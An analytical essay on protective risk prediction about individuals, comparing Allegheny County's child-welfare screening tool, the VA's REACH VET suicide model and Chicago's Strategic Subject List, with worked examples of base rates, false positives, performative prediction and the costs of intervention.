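# Protective Predictions About Individuals and the Harms of Benevolent Intervention

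## How protective forecasts about individuals work

A protective prediction is a forecast that a particular person will suffer or cause harm, made to prevent that harm. Since the early 2010s, public agencies in the United States have used such forecasts to help decide which families to investigate for child neglect, which patients clinicians should contact about suicide, and which people police should visit because they may be shot. The agencies mean to help, and often they already held the information but had no systematic way to read it. But the predicted harm has not happened and in most cases never will, so an agency that acts on the forecast will sometimes send a caseworker, clinician or police officer to someone who was in no danger. That visit can do the person very little harm or a great deal, depending on who makes it.

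### From records to intervention

The systems differ in most details but follow the same basic steps. An agency holds records about people. Modellers choose an outcome to predict and fit a statistical model that relates past records to it. The model then gives each person a *risk score*, a number or tier for the forecast risk. A person whose score passes a set threshold gets a *flag*, though in some systems the flag depends on the person's words. Someone then decides how to respond to the flag, and that response is the *intervention*, which can range from an offer of help to a police visit. Passing the case to someone outside the system, such as the police, a parent or a contact the person has chosen, is a *referral*.

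Several of these links involve choices that no statistical method can settle. Agencies want to prevent abuse, for instance, but nobody has a complete record of it, so modellers instead predict a *proxy outcome*, a recorded event such as a child's removal from home. The threshold depends on how many people staff can see as well as how much risk warrants concern. The human decision matters most in the *marginal case*, a person about whom decision-makers could reasonably disagree, because the outcome then depends on who decides.

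Suppose that 100 people in a group of 10,000 come to some harm in a year, a *base rate* of 1 percent. An agency flags 500 people as at risk, including 60 of the 100. The other 440 flagged people are *false positives*, and the 40 whom the agency missed are *false negatives*. The *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who come to harm, is 60 out of 500, or 12 percent. *Mission creep*, which can occur even when the model is accurate, happens when an agency gathers data or scores to protect people and then uses them for something else, such as prosecution.

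Companies that run AI assistants now apply the same process to conversations. The user's messages serve as the records, and a classifier produces the score. A flag can lead to responses ranging from showing the user a crisis line number to alerting a parent or the police.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its screening tool in August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the tool, which Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built under contract to the county. State law requires staff to investigate any report that alleges abuse as the statute defines it, whatever the tool predicts. Staff use the tool's score only for the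 remaining reports, mostly allegations of neglect, which the county can choose whether to investigate. These made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports that reached the call center in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

Before the county introduced the tool, call screeners could look up a family's history in the county's data warehouse, but they had little guidance on how to weigh it, and the county could not confirm that they had looked. Screeners also rarely learned what happened to the families they had screened in or out. They still review the allegation and the history, but then they run the tool, which computes a score for every child in the household from records on everyone named in the report, including parents and alleged perpetrators. Those records cover earlier involvement with child welfare, the courts, the jail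 and other county systems, along with the child's birth record. Race is not a predictor, but the county acknowledges in its own document that some predictors, including criminal justice history, correlate with race.

The model estimates whether a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates, which is a narrower outcome than abuse or neglect. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that modellers must work with what the child protection system records because true rates of maltreatment are close to unknowable. They acknowledge the concern that such a model may forecast how an institution will respond rather than what will happen to a child. The county answers that the outcome is reasonably independent of the agency because a judge decides on removal, with lawyers present for the parents, the child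 and the county. That is a fair point, but a judge rules only on the families whom caseworkers bring to court.

The first version of the Allegheny tool included a second model, which predicted whether someone would report the family again if the county did not investigate. A repeat report can be a poor proxy for harm. A high score could simply reflect a custody dispute in which one parent kept calling, and Black children are most over-represented at the reporting stage. Vaithianathan and her colleagues dropped the model from the second version, which replaced the first in November 2018. Although the tool predicts removal from the home rather than harm itself, Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years".

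To build the second version, Vaithianathan and colleagues used 45,801 past records of children whose cases the county had investigated, each with 451 candidate variables. They fitted a LASSO regression, which penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero, leaving 126 variables in the model. The model's score, from 1 to 20, ranks children by predicted risk of removal but does not give the probability of it. Each score covers 5 percent of the scored cases, so a child with a 20 is in the top 5 percent. Removal is uncommon. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the county investigated 44 percent of reports in the neglect stream between 2010 and 2019, and that 5.4 percent of reports were followed by a removal within three months.

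If any child in the household scores above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screen shows a "high-risk" notice instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. A supervisor can override the default but has to justify that in writing. When the second version was introduced, 24 percent of reports met this rule. Only 15 percent of individual cases score 18 to 20, so the share of reports is presumably larger because one high-scoring child is enough to classify the whole household as high-risk. Another 4 percent of reports were classified as low-risk and came with a recommendation not to investigate. For the other 72 percent, the screener saw the highest score of any child in the household on a bar that ran from green to red and decided without a default or recommendation, so two conscientious screeners could reach different decisions about the same family.

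Once the county decides to investigate, the work passes to investigators in regional offices, who never see the score. A high score therefore cannot affect how they judge a messy kitchen, and it cannot directly cause the removals it predicts. The investigator visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, may collect medical information, and has 60 days to finish. Some investigations end there. In others, the county opens a case, which can mean monitoring, voluntary or mandatory services, or a request to a court to remove the child.

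Allegheny County's Hello Baby program, a prevention scheme for families with newborns, starts before anyone calls to report a suspicion. Child Welfare Monitor's *Hello Baby* describes a model that uses birth, child protection, homeless-service and justice records to estimate each child's likelihood of entering foster care before age three. The county planned to use those estimates to fill most places in the program's highest tier. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein (2020) confirm in *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* that the first version was in use by September 2020.

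### REACH VET

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the hospital and clinic system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, also makes forecasts without waiting for a complaint. Its program REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment) went national in 2017. Each month, VHA staff run a model over the electronic health records of everyone who has used VHA care in the previous two years, close to 7 million people. The model predicts suicide risk over the next 30 days (Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris, 2025, *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*).

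The prototype had 381 variables, which made it awkward to compute, so VHA worked with Harvard researchers to cut the number to 61. *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, prints the full list. Much of it is what a psychiatrist would expect, such as a suicide attempt in the past month, a recent discharge from a psychiatric ward, depression, homelessness, or an opioid prescription. Other entries look odd, such as a statin prescription, arthritis, or days of outpatient care in the month seven months before the model was run. VHA warned against treating the listed variables as causes. The fitting method searched for the smallest set of variables that together predicted well, so it could drop a real risk factor if other variables already carried the same information.

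The threshold was the top 0.1 percent of patients at each facility, about 6,800 people a month across the country in 2021. At the seven facilities that GAO examined, the June 2021 lists held between 16 and 46 names. Because patients are ranked only against others at the same facility, each hospital lists the same share of its patients every month, whether their overall risk is high or low, and a veteran who makes the list at one facility could miss it at another.

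The list goes to a coordinator at the facility, who has a week to find a suitable clinician for each veteran, normally the mental health provider if the veteran has one. In the following week the clinician checks the veteran's record for gaps in care, such as missed appointments or a specialist the veteran ought to be seeing. The clinician then has to contact the veteran, explain that their statistical risk is raised and discuss what more VHA could offer. Clinicians have no script, but Matthew Miller, VHA's head of suicide prevention at the time, said in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) that the conversation goes something like "you've been identified as being at elevated risk for suicide", followed by an offer of resources and a question about what the veteran would find useful. More than 1,400 veterans appeared on the monthly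 list over 20 times between February 2017 and June 2021. GAO found that VHA left it to the clinician whether to contact a veteran again after a repeat listing.

VHA switched to version 2.0 of the model in June 2025, according to McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, so any earlier study of the program concerns the older version. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that the new version uses 650 predictors. It leaves out race and ethnicity and adds military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, according to the Military.com article *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025).

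### Version 1 of Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The Chicago model was far simpler than either of these, and the intervention that followed the score was far less clearly defined. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, studied the pilot, which the Chicago Police Department launched in March 2013 with a model from the Illinois Institute of Technology. The pilot aimed to find people at risk of involvement in gun violence, as victims or as shooters, but the model predicted only the chance of becoming a homicide victim. It based this prediction on counts of two kinds of link. A person had a first-degree link for each time police had arrested them together with someone who later became a homicide victim. A second-degree link was an arrest alongside somebody whom police had arrested alongside a later victim.

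The modellers summed these links over five years, gave recent ones more weight, and fitted a quadratic curve, so predicted risk climbed faster as links accumulated. For people with many links, the curve produced odds thousands of times those of the general public. Saunders and colleagues think figures that large are probably an artifact of the curve, and the modellers capped the scale at "500+". The formula did not measure a person's own violence. Someone could score high without being on probation or parole, and without any police intelligence that they were especially active in crime.

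Each of the 22 police districts was supposed to receive the names of the 20 highest scorers in its area, plus anyone else who scored 500 or higher. That rule would have produced at least 440 names, but the list had 426 because a central police unit first reviewed the output and added its own intelligence and judgment. The people on the final list were therefore not simply the highest scorers. The Chicago reviewers made their changes before the list existed, whereas a supervisor in Allegheny who departs from the default must write down why.

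The department then left district commanders to tailor their own response, held them accountable for results, and referred them in general terms to the city's existing gang programs. According to interviews, seven districts sent officers to contact listed people on varying schedules, usually at home. Ten told officers to make contact if they noticed a listed person, especially one who was acting suspiciously, and the other five did some of both. One district's approach was closer to protection. The commander or a deputy visited listed people or their families to warn them of the danger, along with someone from a nonprofit that coordinates services for ex-offenders. Elsewhere the response tended toward enforcement. The forecast was that these people might be killed, but the department classed everyone on the list as a "person of interest". Command meetings seldom covered the subject, and when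 they did, the advice from superiors included finding ways to detain listed people for the long term.

### How far a person can refuse

A risk score can lead to a phone call from a nurse or to a court order. One way to rank such interventions is by how much say they leave the person concerned.

| Intervention | What the person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Offered help | Decline it | A VHA clinician proposes extra appointments |
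| Call | Hang up, though the flag stays in the record | A VHA clinician rings to disclose a raised risk |
| Alert to a third party | Nothing, once the other person knows | A Chicago commander warns a listed person's family |
| Investigation | Refuse to cooperate, at the risk of a court order | An Allegheny caseworker visits the home and speaks to teachers |
| Police contact | Decline to talk, but not prevent the visit | Chicago officers go to a listed person's address |
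| Removal or detention | Contest it before a judge, often afterwards | A court places a child in foster care |

The order reflects how coercive each intervention is, which does not always match how much harm it does. An alert to the wrong parent, for example, may harm a teenager more than a conversation with a police officer. VHA is cautious about involving relatives. Facility staff told GAO that they cannot confirm a diagnosis to relatives without the veteran's consent, and they ask for consent before they bring family into safety planning.

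People can also move up the table, from milder interventions to more coercive ones. Under VHA's clinical guideline, staff ask a flagged veteran directly about recent thoughts of suicide at the veteran's next visit. A veteran who intends to die and cannot stay safe may be placed under direct observation and then, typically, admitted to a psychiatric ward. State laws allow doctors to admit patients against their will in some circumstances. An Allegheny investigation can also lead in steps to a child's removal. The possibility of escalation affects how freely people can refuse the milder interventions. A veteran who turns down an extra appointment loses only that appointment, but a parent who turns down "voluntary" services knows, as the agency does, that the agency can ask a court to remove the child.

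## Theory of rare harms, costly errors and forecasts that change outcomes

### Why most flags are false when the harm is rare

A model can catch most of the people who will come to harm and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Three quantities determine the positive predictive value: the base rate *b*, the share *s* of true cases that the model catches, and the false positive rate *f*, which is the share of people in no danger who get a flag anyway. True cases with a flag make up a fraction *sb* of the whole group, and false positives make up a fraction *f*(1 − *b*). Dividing the true flags by all the flags gives

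positive predictive value = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If 100 out of 100,000 people will suffer the harm, *b* is 0.1 percent. A model that catches 80 percent of true cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else would flag 80 of those 100 people and 4,995 of the other 99,900. Only 80 of the 5,075 flags, or 1.6 percent, would be correct.

Even if the model caught all 100 true cases, the share of flagged people who are in danger would rise only to 2 percent. Cutting the false positive rate from 5 percent to 1 percent instead would raise that share to 7.4 percent, but the usual way to do that is to raise the threshold, which makes the model miss more of the people in danger.

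The base rate matters at least as much as the model. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by *s*/*f*, which is 16 here, but the odds start at 1 to 999, so they reach only about 1 to 62. The odds start much higher in child protection. Thirteen percent of children whose cases Allegheny County investigated between 2010 and 2014 entered foster care within two years, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). In that group, a model with the same *s* and *f* would be correct for about 70 percent of the children it flagged.

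### When a flag justifies acting

Suppose an agency contacts all 5,075 flagged people, and contact prevents a tenth of the harms they would otherwise suffer. That is 8 harms prevented, or one for about every 634 people contacted. The other 72 flagged people who were in danger still come to harm, as do the 20 whom the model missed. A more effective intervention would reduce the number of contacts per harm prevented, but never below about 63, because only 80 of the 5,075 were in danger.

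Whether 634 is too many depends on what the intervention does to the people who receive it. An agency should intervene when

risk × share of harm prevented × size of harm > harm done by the intervention

In the example, the risk times the share of harms prevented is about 0.16 percent, so for the intervention to be justified, the harm must be at least 634 times as bad. Death is easily that much worse than a phone call, which takes a few minutes and perhaps causes some worry.

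Forced entry is more dangerous than a phone call. If one forced entry in 500 ended in someone's death, sending police through 5,075 doors would kill about 10 people in order to save 8. Forced entry might well prevent more deaths than a call, but even if it prevented half of the deaths that would otherwise occur, police would break into about 127 homes for each death prevented, and in 125 of those homes nobody had been about to die. The agency could also have phoned first, so forced entry should be credited only with preventing deaths that a call would not have prevented. Forced entry is easier to justify when the risk is high. If a caller says they have just taken an overdose, the risk of death may be 50 percent rather than 1.6 percent, and an entry that works half the time would prevent one death for every four homes entered.

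The figure of 1.6 percent is also an average. People just above the threshold have a lower risk, and the rule has to hold for them too. A program can look worthwhile overall even if its interventions on these people do more harm than good.

Doctors have used this reasoning for decades, and *The threshold model revisited* examines its standard form, which Pauker and Kassirer devised. Anyone who picks a threshold makes a judgment about how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that treating everyone whose risk is 5 percent or more implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating someone needlessly. Health systems set thresholds partly by staff capacity, according to *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*. An agency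 that does the same still makes this judgment implicitly, though it may never have discussed it.

*Selecting patients for randomized trials* offers a way to weigh interventions against the events they prevent. The decision-maker names the largest number of interventions they would accept to prevent one event, divides the total number of interventions by it, and subtracts the result from the number of events prevented. Someone who would make up to 1,000 phone calls to prevent one death gets 8 − 5.1, a net gain worth about 3 deaths prevented. Someone who would accept at most 100 forced entries to prevent one death gets 8 − 50.8, a large net loss, even assuming forced entry works as well as a call.

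Ross, Zuromski and colleagues estimated how accurate a model must be before acting on it is worth the money in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* gives their results for a false positive rate of 5 percent, the rate used in the example. Safety planning with follow-up calls needed a positive predictive value of 0.8 percent for suicide attempts and 0.07 percent for deaths. Cognitive behavioral therapy, which costs more, needed 1.7 percent and 0.2 percent. If the harm in the example were a suicide attempt, its positive predictive value of 1.6 percent would be high enough for safety planning with calls but slightly too low for therapy. These thresholds are for care that patients can turn down, so they cannot justify coercion at the same level of accuracy.

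### High risk and high benefit

A risk model estimates only one term of the rule. It does not estimate how much of the harm the intervention would prevent for this person.

Ranking people by risk works well if the intervention prevents about the same share of harm for everyone. Cutting risk by a tenth lowers it by 0.2 percentage points for a person at 2 percent risk, but by only 0.02 points for a person at 0.2 percent. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* makes this point and adds that even a small harm from treatment can change how much people at different levels of risk benefit. This supports reserving a burdensome intervention for people at high risk.

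But the share of the risk that a visit removes often varies between people. Suppose one person has a 4 percent risk that a visit would cut by a fiftieth, and another has a 1 percent risk that a visit would cut by a quarter. The second person gains about three times as much, but a risk score ranks them lower. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, give the example of a student who is very likely to drop out because the family is moving to another city. Tutoring will not change that. They raise the same problem with the Allegheny tool, where a child may score high because of poverty or because of abuse. Money could help with the poverty, but the score does not distinguish the two.

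Modellers can try to predict benefit directly. *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials* does this for dutasteride, a prostate drug. The predicted reduction in risk was between 0 and 10 percentage points for more than 90 percent of patients, but it was below zero for a few and as high as 45 points for others. A clinician estimated that most patients would want a reduction of at least 10 points before taking the drug. Such a model needs data on similar people with and without the treatment, ideally from a randomized trial, and child protection agencies seldom have such data.

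The purpose of acting on a protective prediction is to change the outcome it forecasts, so a forecast alone is especially inadequate for deciding whether to act. Some economists think that many decisions need only a forecast. Kleinberg and his co-authors compare such decisions to carrying an umbrella, which has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real policy problem like this.

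### What the records leave out

In the Allegheny County Department of Human Services collection, the modellers distinguish the "latent" risk to a child, meaning what would happen if nobody acted, from the risk that shows up in records. To measure latent risk, staff would have to take reports of maltreatment, do nothing for two years and count the injured children. The county's records instead show outcomes that depended partly on what staff did.

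Removal was a better outcome for the tool to predict than the alternatives. Deaths and near-deaths are objective, but only 21 children in almost five years had a critical incident more than 50 days after a report. Official findings of maltreatment were not very meaningfully defined for the neglect reports the tool was supposed to sort.

A proxy can carry an agency's past decisions into a model's forecasts. For example, suppose two neighborhoods each have 1,000 children, 50 of whom suffer serious neglect. Teachers and police report families more often in the first neighborhood, so the agency removes 20 children there and 10 in the second. A model fitted to removals will correctly assign children in the first neighborhood twice the risk of removal. If the agency goes on as before, next year's removals will confirm the forecast. It would be a mistake to treat the score as a measure of neglect,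 but no test against removals can reveal that mistake.

The same thing can happen without coercion. Wang and colleagues cite ImpactPro, a program that predicts patients' healthcare costs to find those with the greatest medical needs. Patients with poor access to care have lower costs, so they can appear healthier than they are.

Successful protection also distorts the records. In another case that Wang and colleagues describe, a model of hospital readmission rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals had been sending those patients to intensive care, where better treatment reduced their risk. A hospital that relied on the score might have stopped giving them that care.

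In a protective program, therefore, a prevented harm looks like a false positive. In the example of 100,000 people, the agency prevented 8 harms among those it flagged. Its records will show 72 true positives and 5,003 false ones, and the positive predictive value will appear to fall from 1.6 to 1.4 percent. If the intervention had prevented every harm, the records would show no correct flags, as they would for a worthless model.

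### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Their example is a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, count both self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions as performative. A protective prediction is meant to be self-negating, because the agency hopes to prevent the harm it predicts.

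Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed population and chooses parameters θ that minimize the average error on data from it. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model. They write D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that results when someone acts on model θ. The model's average error on that distribution is its *performative risk*. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest average error on the data its own use produces, so refitting it on those data returns the same model.

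A stable model is not necessarily optimal, and neither kind of model necessarily benefits anyone. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers in their formula, the stable model forecasts a 62.5 percent chance of heads, which matches the true chance under that forecast. The optimal model forecasts 66.7 percent, which raises the true chance to only 63.3 percent. This forecast is too high, but its average squared error is lower because a more biased coin is easier to predict. If heads were a harm, the optimal model would cause more of it.

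Stable models do not always exist. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is above one half and 1 whenever it is below. This could describe a protective program that always works. The model forecasts harm, the agency intervenes and no harm follows. When modellers refit the model on the new data, it forecasts safety. The agency stops intervening, the harm returns, and the cycle starts again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges on a stable model if the error measure meets certain conditions and outcomes are not too sensitive to changes in the model.

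Even calibration, the match between forecast risks and observed rates, is a weak safeguard. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model can be calibrated to the outcomes it shapes and still have the highest possible performative risk, which is its expected error on those outcomes. If using a model turned every outcome into a fair coin toss, and the model forecast 50 percent for everyone, it would be perfectly calibrated but would not help distinguish people who will have the outcome from those who won't.

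### How a harmful model can look accurate

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) work out what this means for the AUC, the most common test of a model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

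In the main example, a medical center wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer cancer patients. It decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest, and these patients have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center now withholds it from the patients it would help most.

Suppose a center has 100 patients with slow tumors and 100 with fast tumors, and used to give them all radiotherapy. Sixty of the patients with slow tumors survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Forty of the patients with fast tumors survive that long with radiotherapy, and 20 survive without it. When the new policy withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast tumors, 20 more of them die within six months, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

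The center could notice that only 20 percent of patients with fast tumors survived, although the model had forecast 40 percent. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed nothing that matters, because either the same people got treatment or the treatment made no difference to those affected by the policy change. A loss of calibration can therefore be a useful warning. But if the center refits the model in response, the new forecast for fast tumors will be 20 percent. The model will then be calibrated and stable, and the center will keep denying treatment to people who need it.

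The same problem can arise in intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies patients ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, if their predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent. If ECMO improved enough to save some of those patients, nobody would find out, because none of them would receive it.

Most protective programs instead add an intervention for people at high risk. Suppose an agency that had visited nobody now flags 1,000 of 10,000 people and visits them. Without visits, 100 of the flagged people and 90 of the other 9,000 would come to harm.

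| Effect of the visits | Flagged people harmed | Positive predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% | 0.72 |
| Halve the harm | 50 | 5% | 0.63 |
| Increase the harm by half | 150 | 15% | 0.77 |

If the agency looked only at accuracy, it would scrap the visits that worked and praise the ones that hurt people. The direction of the change in AUC is informative here because the old policy treated everyone alike, as van Amsterdam and colleagues assume in their proofs. Allegheny County already investigated about half of its reports before it had a tool, so a change in AUC would be much harder to interpret there.

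The solution is to measure what happens to people. In the preprint of the same paper, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) recommend randomly choosing which caregivers get access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction is a weaker test, because other things change at the same time.

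### Is human judgment the right comparison?

Wang and colleagues use these problems to make a general case against what they call predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict a person's future and basing decisions about that person on the prediction. They examined eight such systems closely, including the Allegheny tool and Facebook's system for predicting suicide, and found at least partial evidence of seven flaws in every one. They object to the gap between prediction and intervention and to the use of proxies. They also object that errors fall unequally on different groups and that people have no real way to contest a score.

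The predictive value formula shows why better engineering cannot remove all of the inequality. Suppose a model screens two groups of 1,000 people, with 100 true cases in the first and 50 in the second. In both groups, it catches 80 percent of the cases, and 20 percent of its flags are correct. It then wrongly flags 320 of the 900 safe people in the first group, or 36 percent, and 160 of the 950 in the second, or 17 percent. A safe person in the first group is about twice as likely to be flagged, even though flags are equally reliable in both groups. If the first group's higher base rate itself reflects unequal reporting or poverty, the model adds to an existing disadvantage.

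Wang and colleagues point to a glitch that gave some Allegheny families the wrong score. The families could not challenge the error because they did not know about it. Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to justify them, instead of critics having to prove harm each time.

The best-developed reply comes from Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, whose ethical analysis of the planned Allegheny tool appears in the county's collection. They accept that any model will flag safe families and miss children in danger, and that a flag can stigmatize people for things they may never do. But they argue that the tool should be compared with the call screeners who were already making these decisions, with biases and errors of their own, rather than with perfection. They believe that predictive models make fewer errors than experienced professionals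 and that the models' errors are easier to see. They write that it is "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate instrument.

The comparison is sound, but it does not support so strong a conclusion, because results on performative prediction show that a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions. Dare and Gambrill partly recognize this. They ask what good it does to diagnose more asthma if nobody treats it effectively, and their approval depends on training, monitoring, adequate funding and interventions that work.

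They also rely heavily on the county's good intentions. They are less worried about biased records here than in policing, because a high score leads to a closer look and an offer of help rather than punishment. Yet the modellers acknowledge in the same collection that an investigation can itself harm a family.

Wang and colleagues suggest other alternatives to unaided judgment, such as partial lotteries or simple public rules like the age bands that US states used for COVID-19 vaccines. Allegheny had such a rule before it introduced the tool: staff had to visit the family before dismissing a report involving a child aged six or younger. Dare and Gambrill note that Black children seemed to fare better under this rule. Compared with reports about white children, screeners were more inclined to dismiss reports about Black children when they had to visit, and more inclined to investigate them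 when they did not. A fair test would compare the tool with that rule as well as with the screeners' judgment.

Wang and colleagues concede that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harm. The two sides are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest, at least for the Allegheny hotline, where somebody has to decide what to do about each report, with or without a model. The argument is much weaker for programs that create decisions nobody was making before. Dare and Gambrill themselves think it matters that the screening tool runs only after someone has called with a concern, not at every child's birth. Hello Baby, VHA's monthly list, Chicago's list and a company's scan of its chatbot users' messages all run without such a call. For these programs the main alternative is to leave most of the flagged people alone, so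 defenders have to show that intervening does those people more good than harm.

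## Accuracy tests against what later happened

Evaluators can test a protective prediction by scoring people using only the records that existed on some past date, then checking which of them later came to harm. This measures how well the model ranks people by risk, but not whether acting on the ranking helps them.

### How a test can flatter a model

A careless test gives a model information it would not have in use. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* by splitting their Chicago police data by date. They fitted the model on two early periods, tuned it on a third and tested it on a fourth, which began in April 2018. Many researchers instead split people at random, which can put one person in the fitting data and someone they committed crimes with in the test data. Such people often have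 related outcomes, so the fitting data can contain information about the test outcomes.

The choice of people to test can distort the results even more. In a case-control study, researchers compare people who suffered the harm with people who did not, often in equal numbers, which makes a rare harm look common. One such study of 600 children in emergency departments, nearly half of whom had harmed themselves, reported a positive predictive value of 90 percent, meaning that 90 percent of the children its model flagged had harmed themselves. If only 2.1 percent of the children had harmed themselves, the positive predictive value would have been 18 percent.

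The 2.1 percent base rate is the average that *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found in cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients. On average, models in case-control studies identified 82 percent of the people who later needed hospital treatment for self-harm, compared with 46 percent in cohort studies.

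### Suicide

Suicide models often rank patients well by risk, even though very few of the patients they flag die by suicide. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon and colleagues, 2018) reports an AUC of 0.86 for suicide deaths after visits to mental health specialists. The 5 percent of visits with the highest scores accounted for 48 percent of the suicides that followed, but only 0.26 percent of patients with those scores died by suicide within 90 days.

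Earlier models had the same problem. In *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019) reviewed 17 cohort studies of 64 models, with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models had an overall classification accuracy of at least 0.80, but for most the positive predictive value for suicide was 1 percent or less. The reviewers judged the models not ready for clinical use.

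Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 studies published up to April 2025, covering 35 million records. In the cohort studies of suicide, the pooled sensitivity was 45 percent, so the models missed more than half of the people who died, and they wrongly flagged about 5 percent of everyone else. The positive predictive value was 6 percent, with a plausible range of 3 to 14 percent.

The rise from 1 percent to 6 percent does not show progress, because the newer figure assumes that 0.7 percent of patients die by suicide in a year, far above the rate in the general population. Where a study reported several follow-up periods, the reviewers also used the longest, which gives predictions more time to come true. They then calculated what would happen in other groups if flagged people had 10 times the odds of harm of unflagged people, roughly the best average they had found.

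| Group and outcome | Base rate over one year | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| General population, suicide | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Patients leaving a psychiatric hospital, suicide | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Patients treated in hospital for self-harm, suicide | 2% | 17% |
| Patients treated in hospital for self-harm, further self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The 66 percent covers a whole year, but clinicians deciding whether to send someone home need to know about the next few days or weeks. Among patients leaving a psychiatric hospital, 6.5 percent harm themselves within a year but only 2.1 percent within four weeks. Even if being flagged by a model multiplied a patient's odds of self-harm by 20, only 30 percent of flagged patients would harm themselves in those four weeks.

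Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no better than older risk questionnaires and too inaccurate either for screening or for choosing who gets treatment. They would instead assess the needs of every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm and offer them all effective aftercare. Their argument is persuasive for patients already in a hospital, where staff can see everyone, and for decisions such as admission to a ward. It is less persuasive for deciding whom to phone, because most of the values in the table are far above the 0.07 percent that Ross and colleagues estimated was enough for safety planning with calls, assuming the calls work.

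Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. They point out that services with limited staff have to judge risk somehow, and without a model they rely on clinicians' subjective judgment. Five of the 167 models they reviewed performed well on data from outside the original study.

Their review also found that researchers had tested only 14 of the 167 models on outside data, and had checked only 15 during development to see whether the forecast risks matched observed rates. Every development study was at high risk of bias, commonly because the sample was too small or because the researchers had not corrected for the model fitting chance patterns in its own data. A hospital that uses one of these models will therefore probably find it less accurate than its development study reported.

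REACH VET flags the top 0.1 percent of patients by predicted risk, a much smaller share than most of these models flag. During development, VHA found that patients in this group died by suicide at 39 times the rate of all its patients. It expected at least 89 suicides within a year among the roughly 6,500 veterans on each monthly list, or about 1.4 percent. So nearly 99 of every 100 veterans who received the call were not expected to die by suicide in the following year.

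A list this short must also miss most suicides. If 0.1 percent of patients die by suicide at 39 times the average rate, they account for only about 4 percent of suicides. The names change from month to month, so the program reaches more of the people who will die than any single list does, but being left off the list is no reassurance that a veteran is safe.

Asking patients directly misses many people too. McCarthy reports that 72 percent of suicides occurred among VHA patients who had screened negative for suicidal thoughts on a standard questionnaire. Probably the best argument for using a model based on patient records alongside the questionnaire is that it can flag some of these patients.

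### Shootings in Chicago

Version 1 of Chicago's Strategic Subject List included almost none of the people it was meant to protect. The city had 405 homicides in the year after the police department issued the list. Saunders and colleagues found that only three of the victims were on it, or 0.7 percent of the 426 people listed.

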